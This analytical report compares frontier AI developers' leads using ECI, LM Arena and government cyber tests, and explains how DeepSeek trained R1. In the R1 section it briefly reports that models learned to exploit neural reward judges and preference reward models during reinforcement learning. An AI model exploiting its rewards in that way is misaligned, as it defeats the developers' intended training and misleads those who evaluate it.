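Safety measures add another source of error. When a request to Fable 5 triggers its safeguards, an evaluator using Anthropic's programming interface gets a refusal and can either pass the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8 or count the task as a failure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that evaluators chose differently. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks. If Fable 5 could have solved 60% of those tasks, counting them all as failures would lower its score by nearly 5 points out of 100, which is more than enough to change who leads.

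### Crowding on LM Arena

A single close result has less effect on gaps measured across many models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) followed 422 models from 59 organisations on LM Arena between March 2024 and September 2026, using ratings in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold, so the narrowing was not just the result of a few companies releasing more models.

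This is good evidence that Arena's voters found the top models harder to tell apart, but weaker evidence that the models became closer in capability. Once two models both answer ordinary requests well, voters choose between them almost at random or by style, so the ratings converge even if one model is far better at hard problems. A growing list also tends to bring the 50th model closer to the leader, because 50th place is the middle of a list of 100 but the top sixth of a list of 300.

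The ECI doesn't depend on votes, and on its September scores the top of the field became much less crowded than on Arena:

| Distance from the leader to | ECI gap, end of July 2024 | ECI gap, 1 September 2026 | Change on the ECI | Change on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th-ranked model | 4.0 | 5.4 | +33% | −53% |
| 20th-ranked model | 8.9 | 7.4 | −17% | −61% |

Each score has an error of several points, so the ECI changes could easily be zero. They do not look like a halving, however, and saturation of votes is a plausible reason for the difference. Measured in months, the 10th-ranked model on ECI did get closer to the frontier. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by about 6 points a year, so a gap of 4.0 points equalled about eight months of progress. At the later rate of 14 points a year, a gap of 5.4 points equals less than five months.

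Raman and colleagues also tested whether developers improve most where they are furthest behind. They studied 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers got a new top-rated model. For each category, they compared the developer's gap to its best rival before the change with the new model's improvement. They adjusted for the developer's usual improvement in that category and for general progress in the quarter. The catch-up coefficient was 0.48, so a gap 10 points wider than usual went with 4.8 points more improvement than usual. The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

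A positive coefficient is consistent with a negative λ in the gap equation, which means that wide gaps close faster. But it does not estimate λ, because it measures improvement per release in one category rather than the yearly change in a company's overall gap. Comparing only the categories within each release raised the coefficient to 0.95, which suggests that much of the pattern comes from developers fixing their own weak subjects. A further test separated the developer's own previous rating from its best rival's. Given the developer's previous rating, the rival's rating did not help predict the new model's rating, so a developer that is weak in mathematics seems to improve there whether or not a rival is far ahead.

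Regression to the mean could also produce apparent catch-up. If an unlucky run of votes makes a model's rating too low, a successor with ordinary luck seems to improve. When the researchers corrected for this with Arena's published error estimates, the coefficient fell only slightly, from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 votes into random halves and calculated separate ratings from each half. Luck alone produced a coefficient of about 0.10, far below 0.48, though these votes covered only four months of 2025 and three of the eight categories.

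Noise in the votes therefore explains little of the result. The quality of the releases themselves can still regress to the mean, because an unusually poor release is often followed by a more ordinary one. The method also compares each developer with its own average over only about nine releases, and in a series that short, even ratings that drifted at random would seem to return to their average. The coefficient ranged from 0.33 to 0.95 across the researchers' own checks, so it is better evidence that weak areas tend to improve than of how fast they improve.

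Use of the models also spread out among developers. On OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many companies' models, Raman and colleagues found that the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. They calculated this number by squaring each developer's share of tokens, adding up the squares and dividing one by the total. Four developers with 25% each give an effective number of four, while one with 70% and three with 10% each give about 1.9.

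This shows that more companies had models good enough, or cheap enough, for OpenRouter's customers to choose, but not that those models were equally capable. Models within 150 rating points of Arena's leader received 70% of the tokens, but the leader should win about 70% of votes against a model 150 points below it. OpenRouter also handles only a small part of AI use, and its customers probably switch between companies more readily than most.

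The paper's theoretical model, in which developers' performance converges, assumes that additional investment eventually brings smaller and smaller gains in capability. A self-reinforcing lead would violate that assumption, so the model explains how convergence can happen but gives no reason to expect it when AI systems are improving AI research.

### Models that the rankings leave out

All these comparisons depend on models that outsiders can test. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but gave only selected organisations access because the model can find and exploit software weaknesses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model calls it the company's most capable. Anthropic's staff had had access to an early version since 24 February. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model broadly outperformed the two-month-old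 Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model without putting it on sale.

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier models. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released publicly nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was 1.0 point above that trend. So Anthropic had a model about 4.5 points better than the best one it sold to the public, a gap equal to about four months of its usual progress.

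That was enough to change who was ahead. On Epoch's public scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro led in mid-April with 158.6 points, and Opus 4.7 scored 155.9. If the 4.5-point difference carries over to that scale, Mythos Preview would have scored about 160.4, putting Anthropic nearly 2 points ahead instead of almost 3 behind. The two scales use different benchmarks, so this estimate is rough, but it also casts doubt on the large OpenAI lead that Opus 4.8 implied in May. Part of that gap came from Anthropic's choice of which model to release.

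OpenAI also had unreleased models. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one score and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. But *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of the public test results, judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tied with it on the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests. Mythos Preview was slightly ahead on one of those tests, by 3 to 2, with very wide uncertainty. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so OpenAI was almost certainly already testing a similar model at the time of the announcement. Mythos Preview may therefore have been only weeks ahead of its nearest competitor, even though it was far ahead of what the public could use.

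Anthropic reduced the difference between its restricted and public models in June. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of the same model, with Fable 5 the one for general use. Independent evaluators could test only Fable 5. Soon after the launch, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic had suspended access to both models because of a US government directive, so for a time customers couldn't use the new leader of the ECI. Anthropic has also restricted later Mythos models, and its page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to the preceding version, Mythos 5.1, as limited to "a small set of vetted organizations".

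The time between a model's first internal version and its release has varied widely. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay by Buck and Anders for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives some examples. OpenAI finished the main training run for GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for about ten months. Those periods include further training and testing, so they overstate how long the finished models waited. Anthropic published results for Mythos Preview roughly a month after its staff began using it.

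Buck and Anders guess that working inside a frontier company is worth about as much as seeing public information two and a half months early. This guess covers safety methods and company plans as well as capabilities, so it is not an estimate of how far internal models are ahead of public ones. They think companies now release most models soon after finishing them, because competitors would overtake anyone who waited.

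The public ranking can be in the wrong order if some companies wait longer than others to release their models. If they all waited equally long, it would only be out of date. At 14 points a year, a company that holds its models back two months longer than its rival loses about 2.3 points in the public ranking, slightly more than the median winning margin. Each turnover is therefore evidence about which company released a better model, and only indirectly about which company could build one.

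The error could also grow when a lead matters most. Buck and Anders expect competition to shorten delays in the near term, but think this could reverse if one company's AI systems speed up its research and put it solidly ahead. That company would then have less need to release its best models to keep customers. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* adds that such a company would have strong reason to guard a system that accelerates research, and might never release it. Its public models could then lose first place while its actual lead grew.

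## How quickly was the first reasoning model matched?

OpenAI's o1 is the clearest test of whether a secret method can protect a lead. OpenAI had found a new way to improve its models and kept the details secret. The method brought the two largest jumps in the ECI record, but DeepSeek matched o1's best-known mathematics result about four months after OpenAI announced it, and Google passed o1 on the ECI two months later. OpenAI had previewed a stronger model by then, so rivals took longer to catch up with OpenAI than with o1.

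### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It released an early version, o1-preview, the same day and the full model in December. The announcement gave results for both. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1-preview solved 44.6% of the problems and o1 solved 74.4%, while the older GPT-4o solved about a tenth. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, o1-preview scored 73.3% and o1 scored 77.3%.

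OpenAI explained the approach only in outline. It had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Two charts showed o1's AIME accuracy rising with the computing power used for training and with the computing power used to think about each question. In both charts, each doubling of computing power brought a roughly similar gain. OpenAI also published several of o1-preview's complete chains of thought on hard problems.

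The announcement did not name the learning algorithm, describe the training questions or give the model's size. In ChatGPT, users saw only a model-generated summary of the chain of thought. OpenAI's stated reasons for hiding the raw chain included competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring it for signs of manipulation. The competitive concern makes sense because a rival could have used millions of raw chains as training examples.

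Other developers therefore learned that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked, and that more computing power made it work better. They still had to find out how to do it.

### The followers, from November 2024 to March 2025

The table compares o1 with the models that followed it. The test results are the developers' own, based on one attempt per question. The ECI scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 edition.

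| Date | Model | Developer | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 44.6% | 73.3% | 135.8 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 (results from September) | OpenAI | 74.4% | 77.3% | 142.7 |
| 20 Nov 2024 | R1-Lite preview | DeepSeek | 52.5% | 58.5% | – |
| 27 Nov 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 50.0% | 65.2% | – |
| 19 Dec 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (results from January update) | Google | 73.3% | 74.2% | 136.2 |
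| 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79.8% | 71.5% | 139.7 |
| 20 Jan 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 77.5% | – | – |
| 24 Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 61.3% | 78.2% | 141.8 |
| 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 92.0% | 84.0% | 144.6 |

The first follower appeared 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. On 20 November DeepSeek (2024) claimed that its R1-Lite preview matched o1-preview on the AIME and on MATH, a set of competition problems. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, DeepSeek's model beat o1-preview on three of six benchmarks, including MATH by 91.6% to 85.5%. It trailed o1-preview by about 15 points on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek also let users read the full chain of thought, which OpenAI had refused to do.

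A week later Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ, a much smaller model that anyone could download. Willison (2024) wrote in *QwQ* that OpenAI's work on o1 had clearly inspired the model. QwQ also beat o1-preview on the AIME and MATH but scored 8 points lower on GPQA Diamond. Neither November model came close to the 74.4% that OpenAI had already reported for the full o1 on the AIME.

Both followers caught up in mathematics before science, probably because a program can check the answer to a competition problem, which makes mathematics easy to practise by trial and error. Hard science questions also require knowledge that a model mostly picks up in its earlier training.

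Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December. The January update came within about 1 point of o1 on the AIME and 3 points on GPQA Diamond. On the ECI, a broader measure, it had caught up with o1-preview but was still 6.5 points behind o1.

DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 both appeared on 20 January 2025, and both beat o1's September result on the AIME. R1's margin was 5.4 points, which is less than one question on a 15-question paper. The version of o1 that OpenAI released in December scored 79.2%, so it is fairer to call the AIME result a tie. R1 remained about 6 points behind o1 on GPQA Diamond and 3 points behind on the ECI. The ECI gap is probably real, because Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the two models do not overlap. Kimi k1.5, unlike R1, could also read images. It scored 70% on MMMU, which tests university-level questions with pictures and diagrams, while o1 scored 78.2%.

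Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly exceeded o1 on GPQA Diamond, where the Chinese models were weak, but trailed it by 13 points on the AIME. Its ECI score was 0.9 points below o1's, well within the margin of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model from a company other than OpenAI to beat o1 on all three measures in the table.

How long the followers took depends on when the clock starts:

| Follower's achievement | After OpenAI announced o1 | After OpenAI released the full o1 |
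|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 matches o1 on the AIME | 130 days | 34 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro passes o1 on the ECI | 194 days | 98 days |

The announcement is the better starting point for a test of secrecy, since that is when rivals learned that the method worked. But according to Buck and Anders, OpenAI had already kept o1 secret for about ten months. DeepSeek's lag was about fourteen months if counted from the start of that period. This overstates the lag, because the earliest internal version was presumably much weaker than the September version. Still, no rival released a comparable model while OpenAI kept the whole project secret, and several did within months of the announcement. Hiding the method's existence seems to have protected OpenAI better than hiding its details.

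### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek published its method along with the model, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and later expanded the paper. In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large language model it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The model has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to this base model, without showing it any worked examples, and called the result R1-Zero.

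In each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. Simple programs scored the answers by comparing final results with known solutions in mathematics and by running the model's code on test cases in coding. The model could earn one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and conclusion between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit the weaknesses of such judges.

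The scores then had to become a training signal. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In a group of four answers, where each can earn 1 point for a correct result and 1 point for the right format, the mean reward is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71.

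| Answer | Correct? | Right format? | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 2 | +1 | +1.41 |
| B | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | No | No | 0 | −1 | −1.41 |

Training makes the model more likely to write text like answer A and less likely to write text like answer D. Answers B and C have little effect. GRPO limits how strongly one update can reward a change in an answer's probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

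An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, usually needs a second neural network of similar size to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computing power. DeepSeek's researchers had published GRPO in early 2024, so DeepSeek already had this algorithm when OpenAI announced o1 that September.

The formula also shows why the base model matters so much. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong in the same way, they all get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek-V3-Base solved 15.6% of AIME problems before this training. If every question were that hard, at least one of 16 answers would be correct about 93% of the time. For a base model that succeeds only 1% of the time, the figure is about 15%. Real questions vary in difficulty, but a stronger base model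 can learn from far more of them in this kind of training.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. With a majority vote over several attempts it reached 86.7%, compared with 83.3% for o1 using 64 attempts. Its answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, though DeepSeek had given it no examples of either.

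R1-Zero was hard to read, however, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several further stages:

| Model | What DeepSeek did at this stage | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model alone | 77.9% |
| R1 Dev1 | Training on thousands of readable worked examples | 59.0% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% |
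| R1 Dev3 | Training on about 800,000 selected examples, a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning | 78.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on both reasoning problems and general requests | 79.8% |

The readable examples for the first of these stages came largely from R1-Zero itself. DeepSeek kept its correct answers, had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a clearer style and asked people to check the results. For general requests in the final stage, where no program could check the answer, DeepSeek used neural networks trained to predict which response people would prefer. It used those rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them if it trained with them for longer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since revised to cover R1, similarly explains that training can safely add rewards based on preferences only after checkable rewards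 have established the reasoning skills, which are fragile at the start.

The later stages made R1 far more useful as a chatbot but added only 1.9 points on the AIME. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 71.5%, about 4 points lower than R1-Zero. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 could not use tools such as search engines. It also said that R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering, because slow tests had made large-scale reinforcement learning impractical for those tasks. These gaps help explain why R1 matched o1 on a mathematics exam but trailed it on the ECI.

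### What R1 cost, and what the small reproductions showed

DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 in January 2025. It put the cost at $294,000 in the Nature version of the paper, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The base model cost a separate $6 million or so, which means the reasoning training was less than 5% of the total.

Even the combined figure leaves out much of what R1 cost to develop. heise online's *Deepseek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips. HyperAI Super Neural's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* gives the training time as about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek had assumed for DeepSeek-V3, those roughly 142,000 chip-hours would cost about $285,000, nearly all of the reported $294,000. That leaves almost nothing for failed experiments,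 earlier research or salaries. The $294,000 is best read as the rental price of the successful runs, which is much less than a company starting from scratch would have to spend.

A company that already had a strong base model, though, could turn it into a reasoning model cheaply once somebody knew how. A leader therefore can't rely on the cost of such a step to keep rivals from following.

Others soon trained reasoning models for even less money. In early 2025, a team led from Stanford University built s1 by training a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about $20 at $3 per chip-hour. The researchers could also make the model reason for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Together, the training and this method raised the model's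 AIME score from 27% to 57%, well above o1-preview's 44.6%.

A thousand examples cannot teach a model much new mathematics. More plausibly, Alibaba's model already had most of the necessary knowledge and learned from the examples to work at length and check itself. So s1 is good evidence that developers can cheaply draw reasoning out of a strong base model.

s1 is not evidence that anyone could reach the frontier for $20. That price leaves out what Alibaba spent on the base model and what Google spent on the model that wrote the training examples. s1 was also well below the frontier. It trailed the full o1 by 18 points on the AIME and scored about 60% on GPQA Diamond, 14 points below even o1-preview.

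Claims about even smaller models need similar care. *RLVE* (2025) cites DeepScaleR, whose developers announced in their title that their 1.5-billion-parameter model had surpassed o1-preview. They started from a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs. Their model scored 43.1% on the AIME, above the 40.0% they listed for o1-preview but below the 44.6% OpenAI had reported.

On 5 March 2025, 44 days after R1's release, the Qwen team introduced a new QwQ-32B model, which was smaller than R1 at 32 billion parameters, and described its performance as comparable (Willison, 2025, *QwQ-32B*). DeepSeek had made this easier by publishing its method and its model. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that the licence also allowed others to train new models on R1's outputs. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand"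 (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*). OpenAI's secrecy therefore stopped protecting the general method in January 2025, though it may still have protected some details.

### Did DeepSeek copy o1?

R1 would be much weaker evidence against lasting leads if DeepSeek had needed o1 to build it. A follower that learns from the leader's outputs can come close but may struggle to get ahead, and the leader can try to cut off its access. According to Scientific American, media reports in January 2025 suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation.

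During peer review, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Outsiders cannot check this directly because DeepSeek did not publish its training data. The denial covers only reasoning examples, so it does not rule out other uses of OpenAI's outputs.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the base model's training data as ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledges that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. The base model may have indirectly picked up knowledge from those models. DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose.

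The course of R1-Zero's training is better evidence than the denial. The base model solved only 15.6% of AIME problems, whatever it had absorbed from the web. Its score rose to 77.9% during reinforcement learning, in which it practised on its own answers and a program marked them, so there was no obvious place for copied chains of thought. OpenAI had also hidden o1's raw chains, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected them through ChatGPT.

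The account of R1-Zero still comes from DeepSeek, but other laboratories have tested the method. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the Nature paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but that replication attempts elsewhere suggested the method was probably good enough without them. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found DeepSeek's rebuttal as convincing as a published rebuttal could be.

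Copied reasoning therefore probably doesn't explain most of R1's improvement. A smaller contribution from OpenAI's models is harder to rule out. AI-written solutions on the web could have helped the base model get its first few problems right, and reinforcement learning depends on those early successes. How much they helped is unknown.

### What OpenAI still had

DeepSeek's R1 matched o1, but OpenAI had previewed o1's successor, o3, a month before R1 appeared. The preview came on 20 December 2024, three days after OpenAI made the full o1 widely available to developers. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 96.7% on the AIME and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 79.8% and 71.5% for R1.

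The next table shows how OpenAI's ECI advantage over its best rival changed, first counting only released models and then treating o3 as available from the day of its preview.

| Date | Best rival model | Gap, released models only | Gap, counting o3 from its preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Sep 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 11 Dec 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 Dec 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.5 | 11.9 |
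| 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| 24 Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 2.4 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.4 | 2.4 |

A self-reinforcing lead should have widened after a jump as large as o1's. Among released models, OpenAI's lead instead fell from 7.5 points to 0.9 in about ten weeks, halving roughly every three weeks. That pace is weak evidence about λ, because the followers had started well before OpenAI released the full o1 and happened to finish within a few weeks of one another. The direction of the change is more informative, and it is the same in both columns.

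Between September and December, Google and Anthropic removed most of OpenAI's initial advantage on the ECI with better conventional models, before either had released a reasoning model. Improving conventional models therefore still helped competitors catch up after the first reasoning model appeared.

The last column is less reliable than the middle one. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 differed from the version it previewed in December, so its ECI score may not apply to the earlier version. OpenAI was also presumably working on still better models by March, so its real advantage that month could have been larger than 2.4 points. Public results cannot show whether that advantage was growing.

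OpenAI's rivals took longer to surpass o3 than o1. No model from another company exceeded o3's ECI score until Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, 216 days after o3's release and 333 days after its preview. For o1, it took 98 days from release. The difference depends on a tiny margin, though, because xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 84 days after o3's release.

DeepSeek, the follower that had come closest in January, fell somewhat further behind. It updated R1 in May 2025, and *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1* described the new version as approaching o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The new version was 5.1 points behind o3 on the ECI, whereas the first R1 had been 3.0 points behind o1.

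## How far behind are Chinese developers and open-weight models?

DeepSeek matched o1 only after OpenAI had previewed a better model, and Chinese developers have repeated that pattern since. They pass an American model months after its release, when a newer American model is already ahead. On broad measures, the best Chinese models were about seven months behind on average. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were behind by a similar amount, because most of them are now Chinese. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was much less than seven months behind on some tests, but not on others.

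### The Chinese lag on the ECI

American companies built every model that has led the ECI since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed them by seven months on average, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. Epoch measures each day's lag as the time since the leading American model was last no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within 1 point as equal. The lag grows by a day for each day without a better Chinese model, and drops suddenly when one is released. The maximum comes from the start of the record, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024.

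Epoch AI's data for this finding end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. In scores Epoch published with a later analysis, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 on 27 January 2026, 286 days after o3's release. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 on 20 April, 256 days after GPT-5's release. Neither model came close to first place. K2.6 was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro when it was released, and three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to almost 8 points.

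The lag for a single model depends on which release it is measured from. Kimi K2.6 outscored GPT-5 but came out more than eight months later. However, the top American score hardly rose after GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro was the earliest model with a higher score than K2.6, so Epoch's method measures the lag from its release, which puts K2.6 five months behind.

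Newer Chinese models don't seem to have changed the average lag much. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests, and quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying six to nine months. These figures are not fully independent, since much of the debate relies on Epoch's index.

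### Why the open-weight lag looks shorter

Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models are lower. In October 2025, it estimated that these models had lagged by an average of three months since January 2023, with a gap of about 7 ECI points. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

At the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap should take about seven months to close (8 / 14 × 12), rather than four. Most of the difference comes from Epoch's generous definition of catching up. Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates all the scores each time. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an old leader if the model beats that leader in at least 5% of these reruns.

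If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the average lag rises to six months. The remaining month is small enough to come from rounding and the frontier's uneven progress. The leading score rose by about 8 points between mid-November 2025 and early March 2026, a gain that would take roughly seven months at the usual rate. When the leading score rises that fast, a given gap in points represents less time than usual.

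The four-month figure is useful for estimating which older model an open-weight model might plausibly equal. A figure of six or seven months is better for measuring how well a lead lasts, because it doesn't count uncertainty in the scores in the follower's favor.

The different definitions also help explain why Epoch found a lag of three months for open-weight models up to October 2025 but seven months for Chinese models over almost the same period. The Chinese estimate allows a tolerance of only 1 point, while ECI scores are often uncertain by several points. Another reason is that the best open-weight model was not always Chinese. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 1 to 2 points behind the leader, depending on the edition of the index.

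### How close Kimi K3 came

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights on 27 July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which is building the visible part of websites and apps. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text, at 40% lower cost. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that K3 had cut the lag of Chinese or open-weight models to about three to five months, from a disputed six to nine.

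Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a research organisation in Washington, went further and wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 was the first publicly available model to score higher than K3 on that index, and Anthropic released it on 9 June, 37 days before K3's announcement. By Epoch's method, the lag would therefore be just over five weeks.

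That is the strongest evidence for a much shorter lag, but it concerns one index on one day. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compared the models on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12. Even though Moonshot had chosen the tests, K3 lost to Fable 5, the leading public model, on about two-thirds of them.

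The near-tie also didn't last. By late November, Ahmed reports, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Like xAI's Grok 4 a year earlier, K3 came close to the top, and then its American rivals released better models.

### What government tests found

Two government bodies test Chinese models directly: the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their tests are useful because they include private questions, which developers cannot easily prepare for.

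CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model so far but put it about eight months behind the American frontier, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The tests covered cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek had presented V4 as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then one to three months old. CAISI found it closer to the eight-month-old GPT-5, particularly in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development. It nearly matched the best American models only in mathematics.

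CAISI is part of a government competing with China, and The Decoder warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda. But CAISI's estimate of V4's level is plausible, because Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 on the ECI at about the same time. Its claim that the Chinese lag is growing has less support, because the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady gap.

The British institute found a shorter and shrinking lag on cybersecurity tasks. NDTV reports that the institute placed Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The midpoint of the range fell from eight months to five and a half. One technology executive told NDTV that what took ten months now takes four and that there would soon be no gap, but this compares the top of the old range with the bottom of the new one. Two readings are also too few to show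 that the lag is heading for zero.

In July 2026 the two bodies tested Kimi K3 together. One of their tests was ExploitBench, which, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains, measures whether a model can turn a given software weakness into a complete working attack. It uses 41 weaknesses in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. In the other test, The Last Ones, the model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results:

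| Result | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ExploitBench | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Weaknesses turned into full control of the target | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest public American model did so in six or seven. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures capability, not what ordinary customers can use. These scores don't translate directly into months, but they suggest that K3 was much further behind in difficult cyber work than in front-end coding, so no single number of months describes how far behind it was.

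### Why public benchmarks may flatter followers

Developers who know a test's questions or format can train a model towards it, which raises the model's scores by more than its general ability. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits this explanation. DeepSeek's own report implied a lag of one to three months, while CAISI's tests implied eight months.

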